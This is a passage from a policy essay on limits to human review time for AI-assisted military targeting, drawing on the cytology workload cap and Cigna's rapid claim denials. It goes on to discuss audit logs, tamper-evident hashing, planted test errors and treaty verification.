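- Elissa Slotkin's would ban autonomous weapons from using lethal force without appropriate human judgment. The defence secretary could waive the ban in extraordinary circumstances, but only for a system whose error rate was no higher than a trained human operator's.

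Slotkin's condition is a performance standard for the machine, but no bill specifies how many of the machine's errors a reviewer must catch.

According to Just Security, none of the Senate bills specifies how much time, information and independence operators need for their involvement to be a real safeguard. It adds that the legislation ignores the pace and scale of AI-assisted operations, and that the US military "tends to balk" at restrictions on either. William Hartung of the Quincy Institute, which favours military restraint, told Responsible Statecraft that the bills were flawed and had loopholes, but credited their sponsors with starting a debate. *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, from the Center for American Progress, urges Congress to put robust safeguards in the final defence bill.

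The House passed its version 216 to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing it with the Senate committee's draft in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. Negotiators from both chambers usually settle on a compromise that goes to a vote in December or January, so the final law could differ from either text.

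### The limit on reading Pap smears

US law already limits how fast people may do one kind of visual search. Cytology screeners examine cells under a microscope, most often from Pap smears, which can reveal early signs of cervical cancer. A screener may examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, over at least eight hours of work. A screener who examines all 100 therefore has an average of at least 4.8 minutes per slide.

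Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 in response to a 1987 Wall Street Journal investigation of cheap laboratories, known as Pap mills, whose screeners had financial incentives to rush. Some women whose smears the laboratories had passed as normal turned out to have cancer. The law's detailed rules took effect in 1992.

Those rules reduce the 100-slide limit for shorter periods of work, so someone who examines slides for only four hours may look at 50. The limit covers a person's work across all laboratories, so a second job doesn't double it. A supervisor must also set a personal limit for each screener, based on the screener's performance, and reconsider it at least every six months. Part of the evidence comes from re-examining at least 10% of the slides that screeners judged normal. Under the regulation, 100 is an absolute maximum, and laboratories must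 not use it as a performance target.

It's hard to say how many cancers the cap has helped to catch. US deaths from cervical cancer had been falling for decades before 1988 and kept falling afterwards. The same law also introduced the re-examination of slides, tougher inspections and tests for individual screeners, so the trend doesn't reveal what the cap contributed. The cap did give inspectors a simple violation to look for, and it made it illegal to screen several hundred slides a day. A numerical limit was evidently easier to introduce than a measure of performance, since the government didn't begin the tests nationwide until 2005, long after the cap.

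Software later created pressure to loosen the cap. Imaging systems introduced in the 2000s pick out the parts of a slide most likely to contain abnormal cells, and regulators count a slide as half if the screener looks only at those parts. A screener could therefore legally examine up to 200 slides a day. In 2010, Elsheikh and colleagues reported that accuracy fell significantly when screeners using one such system examined more than 100 a day. The American Society of Cytopathology then recommended an average of no more than 70 a day, counted the regulators' way. The software had made each slide quicker to examine, but the legal limit had risen too far for screeners to stay accurate. An army that capped targets would face the same pressure every time its software improved.

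The cytology rule's proportional limit for part-time work may be its most useful feature to copy. B. handled dozens of names a day, so a simple daily cap of 100 wouldn't have restrained him. But reviewing 50 names at 20 seconds each takes only 17 minutes, and a proportional limit of 100 per eight hours allows three reviews in that time. B. would have exceeded that limit many times over.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

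In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software compared the diagnosis on each claim with the tests and treatments that Cigna would cover for it. A doctor then signed the denials for mismatched claims in batches. One former Cigna doctor said a batch of 50 took ten seconds.

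Reviewing 300,000 claims at 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours. A one-minute minimum per claim would have required 5,000 hours, or about 16 doctors working full-time for those two months. That would have been a minor expense for a company of Cigna's size, but it might have removed much of the saving from rejecting claims worth only a few hundred dollars.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that the software was a simple sorting tool that sped up payment for routine procedures, and that the review came after treatment, so it didn't deny anyone care. The Israeli military similarly called Lavender "simply a database". Both defences depend on the software having a minor role, which makes it harder to explain why the human reviewers did so little.

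Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025, a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed. The insurance plans left decisions on medical necessity to a medical director, and the judge did not accept that a denial by the software could count as a medical director's decision. At that stage, the judge had to assume the patients' account was true. The 1.2-second average made the case notorious, but the ruling was about who had made the decision. A California law that took effect in 2025 also addresses who decides. It requires a licensed clinician to determine whether care is medically necessary and sets deadlines for the decision, but no minimum review time.

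The Cigna case is a useful warning for anyone drafting a rule on targeting. A doctor signed every rejection, so a law that required only human approval would have been satisfied, even when a claim was rejected in 1.2 seconds. Someone whom an analyst wrongly accepts as a target can't appeal, however, as a patient can to try to get the money back.

### Four ways to write a rule

A minimum time would stop the reviewer from accepting a recommended target until, say, three minutes had passed. The software could enforce this by locking the "accept" button while leaving "reject" available at once. A minimum would also limit throughput, because a reviewer with H minutes available and a minimum of m minutes per target can accept at most H / m targets. Three minutes per target would allow at most 120 in six hours.

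A cap on targets per shift doesn't guarantee a minimum review time. A cap of 120 allows an average of three minutes per target, but a reviewer could still rush through all 120 in 40 minutes. A cap needs something like the cytology rule, which lowers the limit for anyone who spends less time on the work.

In return, a cap on throughput lets reviewers spend their time where they need it. Suppose a reviewer has six hours for 360 targets. Half are familiar airfields and half are suspected safe houses, and 1% of the airfields and 20% of the houses are wrong targets. The catch rates come from the invented formula used in the discussion of longer reviews, for a reviewer who can open the full file. Giving every target one minute leaves about 19 wrong ones after review. Spending 20 seconds on each airfield and 100 seconds on each house takes the same six hours and leaves about 14, but a one-minute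 minimum would rule out that schedule.

Requiring teams to record and report review times would not slow anyone down. Commanders, inspectors or a congressional committee could see that a team had begun accepting most targets in under 20 seconds, and ask why. The Schiff and Kelly bills would already require some records of targeting decisions, so adding review times would be a small change. But reports only have an effect if someone acts on them, and the people who receive classified reports may not want to slow a war they support.

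The remaining design would require a force to show that its reviewers catch a set share, perhaps 80%, of seeded errors, which are deliberately wrong test recommendations placed among real ones. Reviewers who met that standard could take as little as 30 seconds per target. If they caught only 40%, even with ten minutes per target, they would need better information or more training. The rule would also need to limit wrongly rejected targets, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error. The force would need a reliable way to remove the fake targets before anyone attacked them. The fakes would also have to be realistic, because catching obvious errors, such as a hospital labelled as a hospital, would show very little about whether reviewers can spot a target based on an old database entry.

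| Design | Planned strikes | Fleeting targets | Defensive fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum time per target | Workable, but wastes time on familiar targets | The target may leave first | Could get the crew killed |
| Maximum per reviewer per shift | Means more staff or fewer strikes | Seldom reached, since one reviewer sees few of them | No help with a single decision |
| Duty to record and report times | No delay | No delay | No delay, and useful to a later inquiry |
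| Required catch rate | Tests during normal work | Tests on recorded or simulated scenes | Tests in simulators |

For defensive fire, the last two designs are clearly better. After the Vincennes shootdown, investigators couldn't recover what the captain and his air-defence adviser had on their screens. A duty to keep that data would have made it available. Patriot crews trained without false alarms before the 2003 war, and a required catch rate in the simulator would have forced the Army to include them.

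Most proposals would exempt air defence from any delay, but the scope of the exemption depends on its wording. Beyer's bill exempts US missile defence systems, so a Patriot battery would be exempt whether it was firing at a ballistic missile due in a minute or at a suspicious aircraft that its crew had time to watch for longer. An exemption based on the time available before the crew must fire would be narrower, but harder to apply during an attack.

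### Would a limit slow down the war?

The most common objection to regulation is that it would give a speed advantage to an enemy who follows no such rule. The Trump administration's policy is to adopt AI faster. Bill Bender, a retired lieutenant general and former chief information officer of the US Air Force, takes a milder view in Air & Space Forces Magazine. He supports oversight by Congress but doesn't want controls to constrain AI unnecessarily, and he expects restrictions to be hard to loosen quickly enough as the software improves.

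A longer review delays each target, but it needn't reduce the number of strikes per day if more people are reviewing. The average number of targets under review at any moment is

L = r × t

where r is the number of targets arriving per minute and t is the review time in minutes. Just Security quotes a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's AI chief that US forces used Maven to deploy munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours during the Iran war. That is about 0.35 targets a minute. If each got a ten-minute review, three or four would be under review at any time, so four reviewers on duty around the clock could keep up, or about a dozen people in three shifts. If each target needed three separate ten-minute checks, there would have to be 11 people on duty. Targets don't arrive evenly, so a real team would need some spare capacity.

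A cap on targets per analyst would give armies a reason to train more analysts before they needed them. Opponents can reply that good analysts are scarce. Israel's Unit 8200 had cut its Arabic specialists before the war, and an army can't train new ones in a fortnight, so a commander might meet the cap by giving the job to people who can't read the underlying intelligence. That is a good reason to test reviewers as well as count their targets, but a weaker reason to reject a cap, because the shortage in Israel was partly the result of choices that commanders had made in peacetime.

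A cap on throughput would require few additional officers at the speeds reported for Maven. One officer signing off 80 targets an hour would get through 640 in eight hours. If each officer were limited to 100 in that time, the same 640 targets would require seven officers.

The objection is more convincing for fleeting targets. A truck carrying a missile launcher may drive away or fire during a ten-minute review. Adding reviewers can't solve this, because the required ten minutes must pass however many analysts there are. Supporters of a minimum time could exempt fleeting targets, but then commanders would have an incentive to classify more targets that way. A cap on throughput avoids the problem because it doesn't impose a minimum wait on any individual target.

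### Idle waiting and unlike targets

If a minimum review time were compulsory, reviewers who finished a check early might spend the remaining time staring at the screen. In the earlier example, a team has 600 targets a shift, 540 of which need only 20 seconds each. A three-minute minimum would waste 160 seconds on each of the 540, or 24 hours of staff time per shift. If that time were spent on the 60 difficult targets instead, each could get another 24 minutes.

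A supporter could answer by setting different minimums for different targets, perhaps none for a military airfield and ten minutes for a house or a named person. This would save much of the wasted time, but a misclassified target could get too little review. The school in Minab was listed in the database as part of a naval base, so it would probably have qualified for the short review. The minimum would have to depend on facts other than the target's label, such as the age of the database entry or the building's distance from homes.

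Conditions also vary within one kind of target. Just Security reports that in early tests, snow halved Maven's accuracy at identifying tanks, to 30%. A minimum review time based on clear weather would be too short for snow-covered images, where the reviewer would also have far more errors to find. A regulator could hardly predict every such case. The cytology rule deals with differences between people by letting a supervisor lower an individual's workload limit, and armed forces could likewise lower the limit for bad weather or a new version of the software. They would have to keep testing their reviewers to know when to lower it.

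### Who the limit protects

A cap could protect reviewers as well as civilians. A junior officer whose superiors are shouting for more targets, as B.'s reportedly did, could more easily say that they have already reviewed the legal maximum than that a proper check takes longer, which a superior can always dispute. The Senate committee's draft would train people to question and override the software, but someone with a queue of 400 targets and an angry commander may not feel able to use that training.

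A limit would also be easier to enforce than the duty to take feasible precautions. A commander who ordered 600 reviews from someone allowed 100 would break a definite rule, even if none of the 600 was a mistake.

A commander who obeyed a three-minute minimum might use it as a defence. After a wrong strike, the army could announce that an analyst had examined the target for the full three minutes. Journalists and judges might accept this as proof of care even if the analyst had spent that time on an outdated file. A legal minimum can also become the normal time. Analysts who used to spend eight minutes on a difficult target might start to feel that anything over three was slow.

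The cytology regulation forbids laboratories to use the maximum workload as a target. A military rule could include the same ban and state that meeting the limit doesn't prove that a check was adequate, but these provisions may do little to change how a busy office behaves. Testing reviewers with deliberately planted errors would better guard against false reassurance, because a team that met the time limit but caught only a fifth of the errors could hardly claim to be reviewing properly.

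Kahn and colleagues treat automation bias mainly as a problem of training and human factors, which suggests preparing reviewers better. They did not examine limits on time or workload, so their results don't show whether training would make a limit unnecessary. A force could reasonably train its reviewers and also set limits. Training is of little use to B., who was told to check only whether the target was a man.

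### Exceptions in an emergency

Any limit would face the most pressure on the first day of a war, when a force is likely to attack the most targets. The commanders who reportedly accepted old data rather than delay the Iran target lists would probably have waived a limit too, if they could have done so on their own authority.

Lawmakers have disagreed about whether to allow waivers for autonomous weapons. Slotkin's bill would let the defence secretary waive its ban on lethal force without appropriate human judgment, whereas the Senate committee's version has no waiver. Ruling out waivers is easier to defend for that ban than for a workload limit. If half of a targeting team falls ill during an invasion, commanders may be right to ask the other half to review more than 100 targets each.

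One compromise would be to let a senior commander suspend the cap for 24 hours at a time by giving written reasons, and to require the defence secretary to report each suspension to Congress. A commander facing an invasion could suspend the cap quickly, but one who had spent weeks preparing the opening strikes would find a suspension harder to justify, having had time to ask for more reviewers.

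## How could review time be verified?

An armed force could have its targeting software log what each reviewer does, and let someone outside the targeting team check the log. Ordinary software can do most of this. Getting access to the logs is harder, because the people who can most easily see them mostly answer to the commanders who set the pace of the work. Without the logs, outsiders have to estimate review time from strike counts and guesses about staffing, and the highest reasonable estimate can be 80 times the lowest.

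### What the software could record

The software that shows analysts recommended targets could log the time whenever an analyst opens a target's file, loads a photograph, plays an intercepted call, edits a field, or accepts or rejects the target. Each entry would identify the analyst, and the last one would include the reason for the decision.

The log should also keep a copy of what was on the screen. According to Oliverio, Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, testified that a small change in the input can make a statistical AI system produce a very different output. Chapa added that it can be hard to reconstruct how a complex system reached a recommendation. An investigator who reruns the software a year later may therefore not get the same result. For the school in Minab, a copy of the screen would show whether reviewers had the 2019 image with the football pitch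 or only the outdated database entry.

Some civilian software already logs human review. Lawyers use Relativity to sort documents for lawsuits, and according to Relativity's *Audit*, managers can search millions of records for a particular reviewer's decisions or logins. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) proposes a separate field for cases where a person overrules the machine. With that field, an auditor could calculate a team's rejection rate without measuring review times.

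### Maven's audit logs

Nobody has published a description of Maven's audit logs. Palantir stated in unpublished documentation seen by CSIS that Maven "is powered by the Palantir Platform", and Albergotti reports that Maven runs on Gotham, one of the company's older products. The public manuals for Foundry, Palantir's general data platform, therefore show what the company can log, but Maven's logs could contain more or less.

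Palantir's *Monitor audit logs* explains that Foundry records who did what, when, and to which data. The recorded actions include loading data for a user, deleting or exporting it, and logging in or out. With similar logs from Maven, an auditor could see when an analyst loaded a photograph of a building and when they moved on to the next file. A reply on Palantir's user forum, *Foundry*, mentions separate records of how users edit data.

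Every event in the current log format must have a standard category, but Palantir's *Audit log categories* says that categories were optional in the previous format. A search of older logs for every photograph an analyst loaded could therefore miss some. Palantir built the storage so that users can add entries but not change them, though a customer can ask the company to remove information "for legal purposes". An outside auditor would need a list of all removals, even though there may be good reasons for them.

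The Pentagon could require good logs when it buys the software. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) takes an imaginary targeting system through the Pentagon's process for buying software and finds that the process includes no dedicated document on human oversight. Other Pentagon policies set general expectations for oversight, but the buying process doesn't turn them into a specific requirement. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) proposes a workflow in which models can only recommend, people review at fixed checkpoints, and full logs support later investigations.

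### An open file and an absent analyst

A file can stay open for ten minutes while the analyst is at lunch. One remedy is to limit how much time each gap between actions can add:

active time = sum of min(gap, m)

Active review time can be estimated by adding up the gaps between an analyst's logged actions, with any gap longer than m seconds counted as m. For example, an analyst might open a file, load a photograph ten seconds later, zoom in after another 20 seconds and accept the target 570 seconds after that. The file was open for ten minutes, but with m set at 60 seconds the active time is 10 + 20 + 60 = 90 seconds. This method undercounts people who study a picture without touching the mouse, so a force should set m by watching real reviewers at work.

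A minimum review time would tempt reviewers to keep a file open after they have finished with it. Honest review times vary with the difficulty of the target, so if the minimum were three minutes and 400 of a team's 600 reviews lasted between 180 and 185 seconds, with all the clicks in the first 20 seconds, the reviewers would probably be waiting for the minimum to pass. But a reviewer can still produce a convincing log by clicking through every photograph without looking at it.

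Batch approval is easier to spot. An analyst might open 50 files at once, leave them open for ten minutes, then approve them all. The log would show 500 minutes of review in ten minutes of real time, followed by 50 decisions within seconds of each other. The software could prevent the false total by counting time only for the file in the active window.

Shared accounts also leave traces, such as 20 hours of target review without a break or activity at two bases at once. CSIS estimates from Maven's growth rate that the system had about 80,000 users by 2026, so auditors would need software to search for these patterns. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, suggest giving each operator a physical key and filming the operator's hands and console. They concede that it is difficult to prove which person gave a command. An operator can lend someone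 a key, for example, but filming would make that riskier.

### Making a log hard to alter

After a bad strike, an officer might want to change the recorded review time from 20 seconds to 200. In an ordinary database, an administrator could do that without leaving a trace. A tamper-evident log exposes the change by giving each entry a hash, a short code computed from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash.

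A simplified version, which can be worked out by hand, multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the review time in seconds and keeps the last three digits. The log below starts from a fingerprint of 100.

| Entry | True time | Fingerprint | Time after tampering | New fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 seconds | 720 | 200 seconds | 900 |
| 2 | 45 seconds | 085 | 45 seconds | 345 |
| 3 | 180 seconds | 775 | 180 seconds | 595 |

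The officer changed only the first review time, but all three fingerprints changed. An inspector who wrote down 775 on the night of the review would know that someone had altered the log. In this toy version, the officer could restore 775 by also changing the third review time to 360 seconds. A real hash covers every field in the entry and has so many possible values that nobody can find a false log to match it.

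The inspector's copy is essential because an officer who controls the whole log can change an entry and recalculate every fingerprint from that point on, and the new chain will look consistent. The software therefore has to send its latest fingerprint to somebody outside the command, perhaps every hour. Secrecy is a poor reason to withhold fingerprints if each entry also includes a long random number, because an outsider then can't work out the entry's contents by trying likely values.

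The paper on decision traces describes two refinements. In Schneier and Kelsey's 1999 design, the secret key used for logging keeps changing, so an intruder who breaks in at noon can't secretly rewrite the morning's entries. The second refinement, a Merkle tree, repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs until only one is left. A court could then use about 20 hashes to confirm that one review was in a log of a million entries, without seeing the others. A medical logging system that the paper cites took a median of 3.2 milliseconds to verify each event. At that rate, verifying a shift with 600 targets and 20 events per target would take about 38 seconds.

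Hashing a log entry does not ensure that it was accurate when first recorded. If the clock was wrong, or one analyst worked under another's name, the false entry still gets a valid hash. Hashing also can't reveal a review that the software never logged. Auditors could look for unlogged reviews by comparing the log with the list of weapons fired, since each planned strike should have a matching review.

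### Checking a sample of records

A computer can go through the entire log and count the reviews that lasted under 90 seconds, so auditors don't need a sample for that. They need one for slower work, such as reopening a file, comparing the log with video or asking an analyst which evidence mattered. The chance of finding at least one violation among n randomly chosen records is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

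where p is the share of reviews that break the limit. If 5% of reviews break it, 59 records give a 95% chance of finding at least one. At half an hour per record, that is about 30 hours of work. The number hardly depends on the size of the log, as long as the log is much bigger than the sample. Rarer violations need larger samples: 299 records if 1% of reviews break the limit, and about 3,000 if 0.1% do.

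If auditors check a sample of 59 reviews and find no violations, they can say with 95% confidence that less than 5% of all reviews broke the limit. Among 13,000 targets, there could still be hundreds of violations. If they find one violation in the sample, the true rate could be anywhere from below 0.1% to about 9%.

These figures assume that auditors draw at random from a complete log. Auditors should choose the records after the software has sent out the log's fingerprint, so that nobody can alter the chosen ones. They may also want to sample hard targets more heavily. In a shift with 540 easy targets and 60 hard ones, a simple random sample of 59 would include only about six hard ones.

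### Planting wrong targets

Seeding known errors among the recommendations tests whether reviewers would notice a wrong one, which even an honest, complete log doesn't show. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 seeded errors, their measured catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67% to 89%. A force that required an 80% catch rate couldn't tell from this test whether the team met the standard.

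Narrowing the interval to about five percentage points either way takes around 250 seeded errors. If one recommendation in 100 is a test, a team that handles 600 a shift sees six tests per shift. The team would need more than eight shifts to complete 50 tests and about 42 to complete 250. Twenty reviewers sharing 50 tests would see two or three each, far too few to judge any individual.

An overall catch rate can also hide a weakness with one type of error. A team might catch all 25 targets with wrong coordinates but only 15 of 25 with outdated files. Its overall rate would be 80%, although it missed 40% of the outdated files, the type of error that most resembles the one at Minab.

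Placing false targets in a live system is dangerous. If reviewers catch 80% of them, they accept one in five, and only a further safeguard keeps those off a strike list. If that safeguard fails once in 1,000 times, a force should expect one false target to reach a strike list for every 5,000 it plants. At 50 a day, it would plant 5,000 in 100 days.

The safest way to test reviewers is on a copy of the targeting system that has no connection to the software that sends strike orders. Reviewers would work through recent recommendations, some of which testers had altered. They would probably be more careful than usual if they knew it was a test, but making the tests a routine part of each shift might reduce that effect. Air-defence crews should take these tests only in simulators, because a false track in a live system could make them fire.

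If a force insists on testing with false targets in the live queue, its strike-planning software should refuse every target by default and accept only those with a code that a separate server issues for genuine targets. A fault would then hold back a real target instead of releasing a false one. Testers would also have to delete every copy of the false targets. The wrong database entry for Minab remained for about a decade, and a false target copied into another database could cause harm long after the test.

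A second team could instead re-examine a random share of real decisions, as cytology laboratories do with slides. This would reveal real errors without anyone having to invent targets. But the team would need newer images or an outside source, because otherwise it could approve the same outdated file.

### Who could do the checking

The table compares possible verifiers, mainly for the United States. Israel and other countries have different institutions, but secrecy creates similar problems.

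| Verifier | What secrecy leaves it able to see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of command | Full logs, files and staff | Judges its own decisions |
| Inspector general | Classified logs and files | The defence secretary can block an audit |
| Legislature | Closed briefings and the reports it demands | Depends on the military for answers |
| Courts | Evidence in a particular case | Few cases ever reach them |
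| Allies | Shared intelligence and joint operations | Reluctant to upset a partner |
| UN investigators | Satellite images, debris and witnesses | Can't compel a state to cooperate |
| Rival states | Damage on the ground and whatever their spies collect | Neither side trusts the other's evidence |

Commanders have the most access to the evidence but the least incentive to examine it. CNN reported that the military finished the first two stages of its damage assessment within a week of the Minab strike, but that leaders held off on the third. According to the version of the story on KEYT, a California television station, analysts from the Defense Intelligence Agency usually carry out that stage, reviewing all the relevant images and intelligence again. The agency also runs the target database that contained the outdated entry, so even the standard review might have required it to examine its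 own mistake.

The Pentagon's inspector general is better placed to verify review time because the office has access to classified records and trained auditors. But US law lets the defence secretary stop an audit that involves sensitive operational plans or intelligence, if Congress is told. President Trump also fired the inspectors general of the Pentagon and many other agencies in January 2025. An inspector general could still be the best domestic verifier if the law guaranteed regular access to the logs, a random sample of records every month and custody of the fingerprints.

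Congress has struggled to get much less than that. In July 2026 more than two dozen senators wrote that there was "no justification for withholding an unclassified accounting" of the Minab strike and asked for one within a week, Stewart and Ali reported. A Pentagon official replied that the investigation was ongoing. Congress's own auditor, the Government Accountability Office, had flagged long-standing problems with the target database in 2020, about five years before the strike, according to The Decoder. The Pentagon didn't fix them in time.

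Congress could make some checks automatic. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy in Focus, criticizes the lack of a rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave harm to civilians. With such a rule, senators wouldn't have to ask for each investigation.

A court martial can examine classified logs in a closed session, but only if the military brings a case. In civil cases, the US government can refuse to hand over evidence by claiming that it contains state secrets. Tamper-evident logs would be especially useful in court, where each side has a reason to dispute the other's records.

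Allies have some bargaining power. An ally could ask for the review record whenever a strike relied on its intelligence or bases, but it might not want to risk losing access to American intelligence. NATO members use Maven, and CSIS describes a feature that tracks which intelligence the United States may release to partners and sends it to them automatically, but that doesn't mean they can see how long American analysts spent on a target.

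### Estimating from outside

Journalists and UN investigators can learn a lot about a strike. The Associated Press, for example, reconstructed the Minab attack from video, open sources and interviews. But outside investigators can learn very little about the human review before a strike, because satellite images and witnesses can show what a missile hit but not how long an analyst spent reviewing the target.

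Outsiders can estimate the average person-time per target from staffing, but they have to guess nearly every number. For the first day of the Iran war, they might reasonably assume 20 to 100 reviewers, shifts of 8 to 12 hours, and 30% to 80% of each shift spent reviewing. The force hit about 1,000 targets, but reviewers may have considered 4,000 and rejected most of them.

The lowest of these assumptions give 43 seconds of person-time per target:

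20 × 8 × 0.3 / 4,000 = 0.012 hours

The highest give about 58 minutes:

100 × 12 × 0.8 / 1,000 = 0.96 hours

A leak that put the number of reviewers at 20 would lower the upper estimate to about 12 minutes. If outsiders also learned that the team had considered 4,000 targets, it would fall to just under three minutes. Leaked staffing and rejection figures would therefore be far more useful than a more exact strike count. Even with those figures, the estimate would leave out any reviews before the war.

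Civilian deaths are even less direct evidence of review time. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports the figures behind Shabibi's study of Somalia. Airwars documented 64 alleged US strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before Maven arrived, and 153 alleged strikes and at least 79 deaths in the two years after. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the increase in strikes accounts for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths.

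The share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians rose from about one in seven to just over one in five. With so few strikes, that difference could easily be due to chance. Outsiders also can't tell which strikes used Maven, and its part in the 2019 Baghdadi raid became public only in 2026. In Iran, Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes, by Foreign Policy in Focus's count, so there are hardly any strikes without it for comparison.

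Testimony can fill some of the gaps, but it is better evidence of what reviewers checked than of the average time they took. Only an insider could have revealed that the check on a Lavender name was whether the target was male. However, insiders see one unit for a few weeks, and they may misremember how long reviews took. In Gaza, the reported times range from 20 seconds to five hours, a 900-fold difference.

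### Verification between adversaries

Domestic inspectors can hold security clearances, read the target files and test reviewers by planting errors. A rival state can't do any of this without learning the other side's targets and intelligence sources. It would have to settle for proof, delivered long after the attack, that a person made the decision.

Gubrud and Altmann designed a scheme for this in 2013, intended for a treaty banning autonomous weapons. It covers weapons that an operator controls remotely, such as armed drones:

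1. The operator's console records what the operator saw, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the commander.
2. A "glass box", whose design is open to everyone, computes a hash of that record and adds the time.
3. The console sends the hash to another glass box on the drone, which separately records when the drone fired.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation periodically collect the hashes. The state keeps the recordings.
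5. Later, the organisation asks for the recording of a particular attack and checks that it matches the hash.

The console didn't control the attack if the drone fired before the console's command or never received a hash. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann 2024) suggests waiting until the recording is no longer relevant to the fighting, probably no more than about a year. Inspectors could pick attacks at random or challenge suspicious ones, such as those in which a force reacted too fast for a human decision. Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible compared with that of the weapons and sees a lack of political will as the main obstacle.

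Measuring review time would require a broader scheme. The main recording starts just before the operator selects a target, but an analyst may have accepted a name from Lavender days earlier in another building. The aircraft that dropped the bomb may also have had a pilot. States would have to link the review log to the strike order with a further hash, and put similar boxes on crewed aircraft and missile launchers. Even then, software could make the real decision elsewhere while a soldier at the registered console clicked "accept". Altmann acknowledges that researchers still need to study cheating systematically.

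The history of arms control gives limited reason to think review time could be verified. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts can check independently, and that AI has no equivalent. Inspectors can't count the minutes of attention a person gave a target as they would count missiles. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets states demand challenge inspections, but none has ever taken place, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). The same paper notes that the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification and that states have notoriously violated it. However, Gubrud and Altmann point to bans that states regularly respect without any verification, including the one on blinding lasers.

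Special hardware might eventually help verify review time. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers whether devices designed to verify the use of AI chips in data centres could work in military systems, but calls the idea "quite speculative". A state could stop the verification at any moment, though it might hesitate if its rival could do the same. The United States, meanwhile, missed a three-day UN consultation on military AI in 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*.

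States could start without a treaty. Altmann suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold the hashes and confirm, when asked, that a recording was genuine. This would also help a government rebut an accusation. If the Israeli military released logs showing ten-minute reviews in October 2023, sceptics could reasonably ask whether someone had edited them since. If an outsider had held hashes of the logs since that month, a match would show that the logs were unchanged.
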